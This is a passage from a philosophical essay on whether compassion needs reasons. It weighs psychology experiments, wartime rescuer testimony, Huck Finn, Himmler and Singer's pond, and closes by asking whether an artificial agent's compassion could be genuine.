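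The rats may have wanted company. Bartal and colleagues had tried to rule this out by releasing the trapped rat into a separate space, and the free rats kept opening the door. Alan Silberberg and colleagues replied in 2014 that these rats had already learned to expect company when the door opened. They reported that rats with no prospect of contact from the start did not learn to free the other rat in the same way. In *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, rats used to freeing a cagemate kept opening the tube when it was empty, which looks more like habit than rescue.

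It isn't clear that the trapped rat needs rescuing. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024) reports that hamsters given the choice tended to stay near or inside an open tube, and that they continued to enter it after the researchers had locked them in it. Rats may mind being trapped more than hamsters do.

Two other findings suggest that distress does play some part. Bartal and colleagues found in 2016 that rats given an anti-anxiety drug stopped freeing their cagemates but still opened the tube for chocolate. *Why help others?*, a review of helping in rodents and young children, describes an experiment in which free rats that could escape into a dark room took longer to open the door than rats that had to stay and watch. It seems that the free rat is upset and that opening the door is one way to feel better, though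 the same review mentions earlier work in which rats learned to press a bar to switch off a *recording* of another rat's screams.

In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) taught rats to open the door of a tube. The rats then opened it more often and more quickly when a cagemate was trapped inside than when the tube was empty. Either wanting to help her or wanting to be with her would explain this difference.

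The conceptual claim requires that concern can exist in a creature without any concept of suffering. If rats are moved by each other's distress, they show that it can, but not that the human concept grew out of such concern. The rats' behaviour is also hardly immediate, since untrained rats took days to open the door.

### Giving without time to think

Besides asking people what they were thinking, researchers can limit how long they have to think, as David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak did in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012). They put strangers into groups of four and gave each person some money. They doubled whatever the players put into a common pot and divided it equally among all four, so each dollar contributed cost the giver 50 cents and benefited the others. Some players had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten seconds. Those who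 had to decide quickly gave more, and the researchers concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them greedier.

In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories, which had agreed on their methods and analysis in advance. Two-thirds of the players told to hurry missed the deadline. When the laboratories left these players out, as the original researchers had, the quick players again gave more, by about 10 percentage points. When they included everyone, the difference disappeared. Leaving players out had probably made the groups unequal, since players who can decide in ten seconds may be more generous to begin with, for instance because they already know what they want to do.

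In a meta-analysis of 82 experiments, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) found a small overall effect of intuition on cooperation. But the effect depended entirely on six experiments in which researchers had told people to follow their emotions. When they excluded those six, Kvarven and colleagues found no reliable effect of time pressure or of other ways of discouraging reflection.

The original result would have supported only the claim about timing, and it now gives less support even for that. It also isn't very close to the case of the injured man, since nobody in these games is suffering and a player who keeps his money leaves the others slightly worse off.

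Rand and Ziv Epstein (2014) collected published interviews with 51 winners of the Carnegie Hero Medal, an award for civilians who risk death to save someone. They asked 312 people to judge how far each hero had acted on intuition or deliberation. The raters judged nearly all the statements strongly intuitive, even where the hero would have had time to think. One student who had pulled a woman from a car in a flash flood said she was thankful that she had been able to act and not think about it.

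Rescuers gave these accounts afterwards, often to a reporter, and people expect heroes to be modest, so "I didn't think" sounds better than "I worked out that I could probably do it." Rand and Epstein also had no interviews with people who stayed on the bank, and who may have acted just as intuitively. The student obviously noticed that the woman was trapped and the water was dangerous. The student may not have weighed these facts, but she surely wouldn't have waded into the flood if the car had been empty.

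### The hurried seminarians

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson tested whether being in a hurry could explain why the priest in the parable of the Good Samaritan did not stop to help. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk, half of them on the parable, and sent them to another building to record it. They told some students that they were already late, some that they should go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

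Five of the 8 students with time to spare offered help, as did 10 of the 22 who were on time, but only 1 of the 10 who were late. Some late students stepped over the man on their way to give a talk about the Samaritan. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, although Anthony Greenwald argued in 1975 that the sample was too small to show that the parable had no effect. The 10% rate among late students is also very rough, because there were only ten of them.

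Several of the late students arrived looking anxious and upset, like many of the people who gave electric shocks in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which suggests that they weren't simply callous. Darley and Batson thought that some had been too preoccupied to realize that the man needed help, while others had been torn between helping him and hurrying to the person waiting for them. In 1978 Batson and colleagues tested the second explanation and found that hurry made people much less helpful when they believed the experimenter needed them, but had little effect when they thought he could do without them.

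This agrees fairly well with Weil, who said that most travellers scarcely notice the body in the ditch. It also partly supports Mencius, who claimed only that everyone would *feel* alarm. It is harder to reconcile with the view that people help unless reasoning interferes, because the late students probably had less time to reason than those who stopped. They weren't arguing themselves out of helping, as Rousseau's philosopher does at his window.

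### Choosing not to feel

Daryl Cameron and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, asked whether people want to empathise. Over 11 experiments, about 1,200 people repeatedly chose between two decks of cards showing photographs of other people. With one deck, they had to describe the person's appearance, and with the other, they had to try to feel what the person was feeling and write about it. They picked the empathy deck only about a third of the time. They said empathising took more effort, and those who found it more effortful avoided it more. People chose the empathy deck more often when the researchers told them they were good at empathising.

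Participants also avoided sharing happy feelings, so they weren't just protecting themselves from pain. Some of the effort may have come from putting a stranger's feelings into words, which a passer-by doesn't have to do. But Julian Scheffer, Cameron and Michael Inzlicht (2022) got similar results when they asked people to feel compassion instead, and found that people were less reluctant to feel it for someone close to them.

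A defender of immediate responses can say that the people in Cameron's experiments were deciding whether to make themselves feel something, not suppressing a feeling they already had. Heyes distinguishes between catching a feeling, which is automatic, and interpreting and acting on it, which takes some control. Cameron's experiments concern the second, but they still show that people can anticipate a demand on their sympathy and avoid it. A pedestrian who crosses the road before he is close enough to see a beggar's face may never have an immediate response to suppress. Kant recognized that people can avoid such demands when he told them not to stay away from sickrooms.

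### Rescuers who said they had no choice

People who hid Jews during the Second World War risked their lives and sometimes had to keep helping for years. *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), by Samuel and Pearl Oliner, reports interviews with 406 rescuers and 126 people who had lived in the same countries but rescued nobody. More than 70% of the rescuers said they took only minutes to decide to help for the first time, and 80% said they consulted nobody.

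The political scientist Kristen Monroe interviewed rescuers at length for *The Heart of Altruism* (1996) and *The Hand of Compassion* (2004), and they repeatedly asked her, "But what else could I do?" One rescuer, Otto Springer, told her that the hand of compassion was faster than the calculus of reason. Monroe thinks the rescuers saw themselves as part of a common humanity, and that this limited what they could regard as an option. Her explanation is close to Bernard Williams's view that character shows in what a person cannot treat as an option.

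Philip Hallie heard much the same in Le Chambon, a Protestant village in southern France that sheltered large numbers of refugees. In *Lest Innocent Blood Be Shed* (1979), he describes how a German Jewish woman came to the presbytery one winter evening and asked to come in. Magda Trocmé, the pastor's wife, said, "Naturally, come in." When Hallie called the villagers good, they were puzzled or annoyed, and told him somebody had to help and they had happened to be there.

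This is the best evidence that people actually experience Winch's "must", and that it is not just a philosopher's reading of a parable. But the evidence has serious weaknesses. The Oliners and Monroe asked rescuers about decisions they had made about forty years earlier or more, and people who remember how events turned out may forget that they hesitated beforehand. Many of the rescuers had also received public honours and had told their stories before. Caroline Moorehead argued in *Village of Secrets* (2014) that a good deal of legend had grown up around Le Chambon.

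The people who didn't help also said they had no choice. In *Ethics in an Age of Terror and Genocide* (2012), Monroe compares the rescuers' "What else could I do?" with the bystanders' "What could I do?" The bystanders meant that they were alone and helpless. Since both groups report a necessity, their testimony can't show that what the rescuers felt was its own justification.

Rescuers who later said that they hadn't needed to think may still have acted for reasons. The Oliners sorted their rescuers by what had first moved them to act. Just over half had responded mainly to the expectations of a group they belonged to, such as a church or a resistance network, 37% to the plight of a particular person, and 11% to principles such as justice. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish, who reanalysed the Oliners' data in 2000, found that being asked to help mattered a great deal. Compared with non-rescuers,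 the rescuers also remembered their parents as hitting them less and giving them reasons more often.

In Le Chambon, too, much of the thinking had come earlier. The village remembered the persecution of French Protestants, and André Trocmé had been preaching non-violence there since the 1930s. Magda Trocmé let a woman in without hesitating, but then went to ask the mayor for papers for her. He refused and told Magda to get the woman out of the village. Magda had to think hard about where to send her, and the rescuers later had to learn to forge papers and keep secrets.

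### Quick responses and reasons

Someone who says she acted without thinking may have had reasons she can't state. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders, who insisted they hardly ever made decisions. One of them had ordered his crew out of a burning house moments before the floor gave way, and he credited a sixth sense. Klein went over the details with him and found that the room had been too hot for what seemed a small fire, and strangely quiet, because the fire was in the basement underneath. The heat and the quiet were good reasons to leave, and he had responded to them without being able to say so.

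The passer-by is in a better position than the commander, because she can say at once that the man was hurt. But a quick response isn't necessarily a dependable one. If being a few minutes late is enough to make most people walk past a groaning man, then the response depends on having time. Levinas and Løgstrup can accept this, because they claimed that the man's need obliges the late student to help, not that he will. But an argument from what people naturally do gives the late student no reason to stop, since most people in his position walked on. A friend hurrying along beside him could have given him the reason he needed by telling him that the recording could wait and the man might be dying.

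## Do reasons make cruelty possible, or do they correct compassion?

If someone had later asked the student in a hurry why he walked on, he could have said that he was late, that somebody was waiting for him, and that the man in the doorway was probably drunk. The students who stopped had nothing to explain. Some philosophers think this is typical, and that when someone is suffering, people mostly use reasons to excuse hurting that person or not helping.

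The asymmetry claim is that helping a person in pain needs no justification, whereas hurting him or leaving him in pain does. Its defenders often add a psychological claim, that compassion comes naturally and people have to reason their way past it before they can be cruel. Rousseau's philosopher, who argues with himself while someone is murdered under his window, fits both claims. But a man who kicks a stranger in a rage, without reasoning first, still has to justify it. The asymmetry claim could therefore be true even if the psychological claim is false.

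### Huck Finn's conscience

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes a boy whose principles are much worse than his feelings. In chapter 16 of Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck starts to feel guilty because he thinks he is helping to take the property of Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. Then Jim says he will steal his own children from their owner if he can't buy them. Huck is horrified and decides to turn Jim in.

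Huck sets off for the shore in a canoe, and Jim calls after him that he is the best friend Jim ever had. Huck feels sick. Then he meets two slave-catchers, who ask the colour of the man he left on the raft. He tries for a second or two to tell them the truth, and then says, "He's white." He believes he has done wrong because he was weak and "hadn't the spunk of a rabbit".

Bennett points out that the reasons in this episode all favor turning Jim in. Huck's conscience supplies principles and arguments that he can't answer. Jim's words make him unable to go through with it, but they don't make him think about the claims of friendship or change his mind about what is right. Twain wrote that in this chapter "a sound heart & a deformed conscience come into collision". If Bennett is right, Huck would have sent Jim back into slavery had he been better at acting on his principles.

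Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, disagrees about what moves Huck. After a long time on the raft listening to Jim's hopes and fears, Huck has come to treat Jim as a person, although he would never put it that way. When he finds that he can't betray Jim, he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person. That is an excellent moral reason, so Huck deserves credit, and he is wrong only in his opinion of what he is doing.

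James Montmarquet denies that Huck deserves praise, because Huck doesn't believe he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this view. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* suggests how Huck could deserve credit without that belief. On this account, he can appreciate something as a moral reason through how it feels to him, without believing that it is one.

The details of the story favour Arpaly. When Jim thanks Huck and calls him his only friend, Huck realises what a betrayal would do to Jim and feels sick. If he had overheard Jim planning to drown him, he would probably have turned Jim in gladly. So there are reasons on both sides, but Huck can state only the ones he learned from people who owned slaves. This still gives the asymmetry claim some support. Slave owners needed arguments more than Huck did and had practised them for longer, so it isn't surprising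 that he lost the argument with his conscience.

### Himmler's reasons

Bennett's opposite case is Heinrich Himmler, who as head of the SS ran the Nazi concentration camps. Bennett thinks Himmler had ordinary human sympathies but his principles overrode them. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, and told his doctor that destroying the Jews would be a great burden for him. Himmler's word is weak evidence of his own tenderness, but Bennett also relies on his instructions about his men. Himmler ordered that those who carried out executions should suffer no ill effects in their character, so he plainly expected them to feel something.

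In *Excerpt from Himmler's Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen* (1943), Himmler asks SS generals to imagine an officer who refuses to make women and children dig an anti-tank ditch because, he says, it is inhuman and would kill them. Himmler answers, "You are a murderer of your own blood", because German soldiers will die if nobody digs the ditch. This gives the officer a reason to be ashamed of his pity.

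This is a strong example for the asymmetry claim, but the officer has also given a reason, which is that the work would kill the women and children. Himmler doesn't deny this, so he has to find an opposing reason.

The pity Himmler was fighting was sometimes very limited. In another passage, he complains that every Party member agrees with exterminating the Jews, and then eighty million good Germans turn up, each with "his decent Jew" who ought to be spared. Each felt something for a Jew he knew but agreed that the others were swine. They had failed to draw the simple inference that the Jews they had never met were probably much like the ones they knew.

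Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) reports on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Arendt says that Himmler had to overcome "the animal pity by which all normal men are affected" when they see physical suffering, and that he did this by turning the killers' pity towards themselves. They could then think about the horrible things they had to watch, and how heavily the task weighed on them, instead of the horrible things they did to people.

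This is hardly an argument. Arendt adds that Himmler seldom tried to justify the killing in ideological terms, and that when he did, his men apparently soon forgot it. They remembered only the idea of taking part in something grand and historic. If she is right, self-pity and vanity explain much of the cruelty that the psychological claim attributes to reasons.

The historian Christopher Browning found clearer examples of reasoning in *Ordinary Men* (1992), his study of a German police battalion that shot Jews in Poland. One policeman said he had shot only children. He told himself that they could not live without their mothers, whom the man next to him was shooting. Policemen who avoided the shooting often described their pity as Huck describes his, saying they were too weak to shoot, not that it was wrong.

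The policeman's excuse is appalling partly because it appeals to compassion. He wanted to believe that he was being merciful. But he told investigators this some twenty years later, and he may have invented the reason after the shooting to live with what he had done. If so, it can't explain how he was able to do it.

Some people reason their way to approving of cruelty without any visible struggle. Bennett's example is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who believed that God was right to torture sinners for ever. Edwards argued that a punishment should be as bad as the crime. He thought any crime against God was infinitely bad because God is infinitely excellent, so eternal pain was "no more than infinite". He expected the saints in heaven to watch the damned suffer and be happier for it. Edwards didn't torture anyone, but Bennett thinks his morality was even worse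 than Himmler's, and suspects that he had little sympathy to overcome.

### Keeping suffering out of sight

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people do harm without condemning themselves. Some are plainly reasons or excuses. People say that they were only following orders, that the harm serves a good cause, that others have done worse, or that the victims brought it on themselves. People also use euphemisms, share the work among so many that nobody feels responsible, think of the victims as less than human, or avoid finding out what happened to them.

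In 1975 Bandura and two colleagues put students in charge of punishing groups of people with electric shocks for bad decisions. The shocks weren't real, but the students didn't know this. Some students overheard an assistant describe a group as an "animalistic, rotten bunch", while others heard that the group was perceptive and understanding, or heard no description. The students gave the strongest shocks to the groups they had heard insulted. The insult did little to justify stronger shocks, so it probably worked by making the students less inclined to think about the people they thought they were hurting.

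Euphemisms work in a similar way. Arendt says that no official Nazi euphemism affected the killers' mentality more than "to grant a mercy death". Eichmann came to think that causing unnecessary pain was unforgivable, but killing was not. At his trial, he was outraged when witnesses described the cruelties of SS men. He was really agitated by the accusation that he had once beaten a Jewish boy to death, which would have required him to look at the boy, but not by the accusation that he had sent millions of people to their deaths.

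In his obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram tested how a victim's nearness affects people's willingness to hurt him. An experimenter told each participant to give another man a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor, and the shocks were fake. Each version of the experiment had 40 participants. When the man was in another room and participants heard only his pounding on the wall, 65% of them went up to 450 volts. When they could hear him shouting in pain, 62.5% did. The figure fell to 40% when he was in the same room, and to 30% when participants had to force his hand onto a metal plate.

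Participants who heard the man shouting through the wall knew almost everything that those in the room with him knew. Sitting beside him must have made his pain harder to ignore, though it supplied no new argument. This supports Arendt's remark about pity in the presence of suffering and Mencius's advice that a good man should stay out of the kitchen if he wants to enjoy his dinner.

But some of the participants may not have believed that anyone was in pain. In *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), Gina Perry reported from Milgram's archives that many participants suspected a trick, and that the experimenter often departed from his script to put more pressure on them. She and her colleagues later found that people who believed the shocks were real were less likely to obey. It is probably easier to suspect a trick when the victim is behind a wall, so some of the difference between the four versions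 may come from what participants believed rather than how much pity they felt.

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher also question whether these people were simply obeying, and think many continued because they believed in the experiment's scientific purpose. When people hesitated, the experimenter first asked them to continue, then said that the experiment required it, and only at the end told them, "You have no other choice, you must go on." In Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, nobody who heard this last order went on. Those people had already resisted three milder requests, so they were the least willing participants. Still, participants seem to have responded better to a purpose than to an order, and the purpose served as their reason to ignore a man's screams.

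Bandura's list therefore only partly supports the psychological claim. People do find reasons for cruelty, but they also keep their victims out of sight, which lets them avoid facing a reason against it. An official who reads "mercy death" in a file doesn't have to think about the suffering of the people it refers to, even though he has no argument for dismissing it.

### Cruelty without reasons

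Much cruelty needs no such preparation. The psychologist Richard Tremblay found that children hit, bite and kick most often between about two and four years of age, and do it less as they get older. A two-year-old who bites his brother has not first reasoned away any reluctance, and an adult in a rage may not have either. A driver who punches another driver may look for a reason only when the police arrive, and an answer such as "I just lost my temper" explains the punch but does not count in favour of it.

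Some people hurt others because they enjoy it. Erin Buckels and colleagues (2013) found that only people who scored high on a questionnaire about everyday sadism were willing to work through a boring task to be able to blast an innocent stranger with loud noise. Arendt says that the Nazis made a systematic effort to weed out men who took physical pleasure in killing, which implies that there were such men.

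A defender of immediate compassion could say, with Backström, that the sadist has repressed his compassion, but then no evidence could count against the psychological claim. It is simpler to accept that people can be cruel as spontaneously as they can be kind. This makes it more interesting that people have to explain cruelty but not kindness, because the difference can't be that one response is natural and the other reasoned. The boy who bites his brother and the girl who picks up a clothes peg both act without reasoning, but only the boy will have to explain himself.

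### Compassion that leaves people out

Compassion can also do harm without anyone reasoning badly. Batson (1995), in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, reports two experiments in which it made people unfair. In one, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a seriously ill ten-year-old who was waiting for help from a charity. They could move her into a group that got help immediately, but then children who needed help more, or had waited longer, would have to keep waiting. About three-quarters of the participants who had been told to imagine how Sheri felt moved her up, compared with about a third of those who had been told to stay objective.

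Sheri and the other children were invented, but the participants believed they were real. They passed over the children still on the list because they had never heard them speak, not because they were callous. In the other experiment, participants who favoured the person they felt for agreed that this was less fair, so they knew of a reason against what they did.

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight, which shows one person clearly and leaves everyone else in the dark. People find it easier to empathise with those who are near, attractive or similar to them, and they can't empathise with a thousand people at once. Bloom adds that empathy with victims often makes people want to hurt whoever they blame, so a speaker who wants a lynching or a war will describe the suffering of somebody on his own side.

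Bloom wants people to be concerned for others without trying to feel what they feel, and to use reason to decide how to act on that concern. His argument therefore counts against choosing whom to help based on a feeling, but not against compassion or being moved.

Bloom and other critics of empathy often cite experiments on the "identifiable victim effect", the tendency to give more to one particular person than to many unknown people. When the toddler "Baby Jessica" fell into a well in Texas in 1987, the public sent more than $700,000, far more than they would have given to prevent similar accidents. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested what happens when people learn about this tendency. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had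 a picture and description of a hungry little girl, and others gave figures about hunger in Africa.

People who read about the girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read the figures gave $1.17. The other half of the participants first read a short note explaining that people react more strongly to a specific person than to statistics. The note made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to the girl. Average donations to her fell to $1.36, while donations in response to the figures hardly changed, at $1.26.

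This result is unreliable, but it would otherwise be excellent evidence that reasoning weakens compassion without extending it. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2024 and found no identifiable victim effect. A replication with 2,003 Americans of a similar experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov also found no effect. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that the effect has failed to appear in field experiments too. An earlier meta-analysis of 41 studies found only a very small average effect, which was reliable mainly for appeals such as a photograph of a child in poverty. If most people don't give more to a single victim, they have no extra sympathy that a lesson about statistics could reduce.

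Partiality towards one's own group has held up better. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated earlier experiments with 1,403 Americans and again found that people preferred to help their ingroup, a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation. So Bloom's worry doesn't depend on the identifiable victim effect.

People may not have to choose between empathy and reasoning. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible with their donations, with 65 people who had donated organs to strangers and 176 members of the general public. The effective altruists were generally better at reasoning, and the organ donors were more empathic. Both groups were more likely than the public to approve of helping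 distant strangers when this did more good than helping someone close. Across the study, people with more empathy and people with better reasoning both tended to help more impartially and effectively.

These are only correlations, and people who donate a kidney are not typical. But the donors are hard for Bloom to explain if empathy always favors the nearest and most familiar person, because their empathy correlated with helping someone they had never met.

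Most people's reasoning about charity may influence their giving less than they think. In 2026, Hornsey, Spence and Chapman combined the results of 124 papers. People who felt more empathy gave more (r = 0.25), and so did people who thought a charity was effective (r = 0.42). But when researchers changed how effective a charity seemed, giving hardly changed (r = 0.03). People may judge a charity effective because they already want to support it.

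### Singer's pond

Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) is the best-known attempt to extend compassion by argument. Singer says that if he walked past a shallow pond and saw a child drowning, he ought to pull the child out, because getting his clothes muddy is insignificant compared with a child's death. He explains this with the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. People in rich countries can prevent deaths from hunger and disease by giving money, so he concludes that they ought to give it.

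Singer anticipates the reply that these children are far away. He agrees that people are more likely to help someone close to them, but denies that this shows they have more reason to. Distance might matter if it made help less likely to arrive, but aid organisations can now get it there. He also considers the reply that millions of other people could give instead, and says he would still have to wade into the pond if other adults were standing round it doing nothing.

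Singer's principle may be too demanding. Taken strictly, it would require people to keep giving until one more donation would harm them about as much as it helped anyone else, and most people think they may stop well before that. Even if it is too demanding, someone who would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save the child in the pond can hardly think that a child's life is worth less than the shoes, and needs some other explanation for never giving anything.

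Singer's argument, like Mencius's, starts with a child about to die and an onlooker who doesn't need to ask why it matters. Singer assumes readers already know they should save the drowning child, and asks what makes the other children different. Readers could also make the two cases consistent by deciding that they may let the drowning child die, but hardly anyone would take this seriously. This supports the asymmetry claim, because the argument only works if the response to the drowning child needs less defence than the indifference to the others.

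It also shows that reasons can help a sufferer as well as excuse neglect. The German with one decent Jew needed an argument much like Singer's. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, describe the evidence that rational appeals change behavior as inconclusive. But an argument can show people that they ought to give even if they then don't.

Feelings can also correct principles. Bennett mentions the poet Wilfred Owen, who was an enthusiastic soldier when he entered the First World War. After seeing men die in gas attacks, Owen called it a lie that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett thinks Huck should have used his feelings for Jim to question his principles about property. Instead, Huck gave up on morality and decided to do whatever came handiest. This will work well enough while Huck feels kind, but Bennett, like Kant, points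 out that people also need something to guide them when their sympathies fail. Nor would Bennett always let his own sympathies overrule his principles. He thinks it was right to fight the Nazis, even though many incidents in the war might have made a decent person want to stop.

### When two people cry out

Suppose a van mounts the pavement and hits two people. A young man with a broken shin is screaming. A few yards away, an old woman slumped against a wall calls out once, quietly. There is a lot of blood on her skirt. The passer-by is the only other person there. She starts towards the man because he is louder, then sees the blood and goes to the woman. She presses her scarf hard against the wound and shouts to the man that she will come to him as soon as she can.

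The passer-by has good reasons for going to the woman first. A man who is screaming can breathe, and a broken shin rarely kills anyone within a few minutes, but heavy bleeding can, and the passer-by can do something about it. These facts correct her compassion, which would have sent her to whoever was making the most noise. The young man is entitled to ask, "Why her and not me?", and Levinas thought that a third party always raises such questions.

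But these reasons didn't make her care about either of them. A man who cared about neither could know everything she knows and walk on, having learned only which of the two was more likely to die. She also doesn't need a further reason to care before she starts comparing their injuries. The young man's question is sensible, but it would be very strange for him to ask her, "Why help either of us?"

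Her reasons also don't make the young man's pain matter any less, which is why she shouts to him and would ask the next pedestrian to sit with him. If she had instead looked at him and said, "He's only a drunk," she would have been telling herself that he didn't matter, not explaining why he had to wait. She could have said it just as easily if the old woman hadn't been there.

Himmler's answer to his officer sounds like the passer-by's answer to the young man. He seems to say that some people will die if we help the others, so we have to choose. But in the same speech he said that he cared whether 10,000 Russian women collapsed from exhaustion only as far as it affected the ditch. He gave the women's lives no weight, so he wasn't comparing them with the soldiers' lives. He was also responsible for putting the women in danger. He added that the SS would never be heartless when it wasn't necessary,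 but he had decided what was necessary without considering the women.

This difference won't expose every bad reason. A general who bombs a city may sincerely grieve for the people he kills and still be wrong to bomb it. We have to examine his reasons themselves, by asking how many people the raid will save and whether he could save them another way.

Kindness sometimes needs a justification too, and causing pain can sometimes be justified. Bennett describes a sick toddler who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she held on to him and sent the doctor away, she would be comforting a frightened child, but she would need a better reason than his screams. The doctor may have to hurt him, and has a good reason to.

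The asymmetry claim survives as a presumption in favour of the person who is suffering. If all we know is that someone is in pain, we have to justify hurting or leaving him, but not helping him. Other facts can change this, such as a toddler at the kerb, a woman bleeding to death, or an illness that only a painful injection will cure. People need reasons to care for someone well as much as to justify leaving him.

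We would expect this presumption if suffering is itself a reason to help, since people have to explain acting against an obvious reason but not acting on one. The van accident makes this account more attractive, because if the woman's heavy bleeding is a reason to help her first, it would be odd if it were no reason to help her at all.

A Wittgensteinian can reply that the old woman's bleeding guides a concern the passer-by already has, much as a boy's story guides his mother's laughter. This may be true of the passer-by, but a pedestrian with no such concern, who looks at the old woman and walks on, still owes her an explanation. His obligation can't come from a concern he doesn't have.

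## Could an artificial agent's compassion be genuine?

Suppose a machine finds the old woman before the passer-by does. It presses a cloth against her wound, calls an ambulance and stays until the paramedics come. She gets the help she needs, and she may later call the machine kind. Whether a machine can be compassionate at all depends on what compassion requires, and philosophers who agree that the passer-by was compassionate still disagree about that.

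### What would a machine need?

According to Mencius, Rousseau and Schopenhauer, an artificial agent's compassion would have to include a feeling to be genuine. A machine that caught every child who slipped at the edge of a well but felt no alarm would protect children very well without being compassionate. Machines could more easily qualify under Brys's reading of Mencius, which requires only a disposition to act benevolently.

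Wittgenstein groups tending a sufferer with wincing, crying and looking into someone's face, as things living bodies do. He says in the *Philosophical Investigations* that people can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it has sensations. This leaves some room for a machine that behaved enough like a human being. He also suggests that it is hard to make sense of a stone having sensations, but that the difficulty disappears with a wriggling fly. Torrance, in *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, sets out a stricter view about rights, that it makes no sense to credit an artificial agent with inherent rights unless it is a sentient organism. A similar view about compassion would exclude any machine that wasn't alive.

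Levinas and Løgstrup would ask whether another person can make a claim on the machine. A sensor can detect that someone is hurt, but Levinas compares giving to taking the bread out of one's own mouth, and a machine that never gets hungry loses nothing by giving bread away. Løgstrup's helper has to use her power for the other person's sake rather than her own, but a machine with no interests could not act for its own sake in the first place.

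Philosophers who treat suffering as a reason to help seem to require only that the agent's help depend on the suffering in the right way. This responsiveness to reasons, as they usually describe it, doesn't require a living body.

### Four machines

Imagine that a city tries out four kinds of street robot, all of which look the same.

One artificial agent follows rules. Its software classifies the shape on the pavement as an injured person, finds a rule to help injured people, and derives an instruction to kneel.

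A second agent, the trained helper, has no such rule. Its engineers put it through thousands of accidents and adjusted it whenever it did worse than a good paramedic, until the sight of an injury was enough to make it act. If the man on the pavement starts to choke, it stops loosening his collar and hits him on the back, and if he turns out to be pretending, it leaves him alone.

Suppose two artificial helpers have had the same training, but only one is distressed by a man's cry and wants him to be all right. Nobody knows how to build a machine with such feelings, or how to check whether somebody has built one.

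The mimic has learned from human writing what people say to the injured. It bends down and plays the words "You poor thing, hold on, help is coming" in a warm voice, but it hasn't called anyone, and it would play the same words to a shop-window dummy.

| What compassion requires | Rule-follower | Trained helper | Feeling helper | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feeling for the sufferer | No | No | Yes | No |
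| A primitive reaction in a living body | No | No | Only if it is enough like a living creature | No |
| Being claimed by another person | No | Probably not | Perhaps, if it has something to lose | No |
| Responsiveness to suffering as a reason | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | No |

The answer for the rule-follower is "perhaps" because its rule could have been written for different reasons. If the city wrote the rule to avoid lawsuits, the robot's help depends on the man's injury only because the injury could lead to a lawsuit. If the city wrote it because injured people need help, the robot's help at least tracks the right thing, his need, though only through a premise. McDowell would also expect any list of rules to give the wrong answer in some case eventually.

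The positions disagree most about the trained helper. It responds immediately, without deliberating, but its response isn't a primitive reaction in Wittgenstein's sense, because engineers had to teach it. It is also the hardest of the four to judge by watching, since on the street it might do exactly what the feeling helper does.

### Standing behind one's words

Robert Sparrow, who attended Gaita's seminars as a student, thinks no training could make a machine moral. *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow 2021) begins with the case of Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, his father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam types the details into an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. He does what it suggests and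 sleeps well.

Most people will think badly of Adam, though nobody would think badly of a man who used an app to work out his mortgage interest. Sparrow explains the difference by saying that anyone could do the sum for the borrower, whereas the decision about the father is Adam's own. If Adam comes to feel remorse, it will be about what *he* decided, however good the app was.

Adam could still ask a friend for advice, and Sparrow thinks it would matter who the friend was. Sparrow takes from Gaita the idea that people can "stand behind" their words. He says that a remark can be profound when a morally exemplary person makes it and banal on a tea towel. Suppose a widow tells a newly bereaved man that grief does get easier, though not soon. She has lived through it, and he can hear that in her voice. The same sentence on a card would do little for him.

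He argues that machines can't stand behind their words because they don't have lives that could show they understand what is at stake. They also lack the faces and bodies by which people tell serious speakers from glib ones. He concludes that if there is no way to tell a wise machine from a foolish one, neither word applies to machines.

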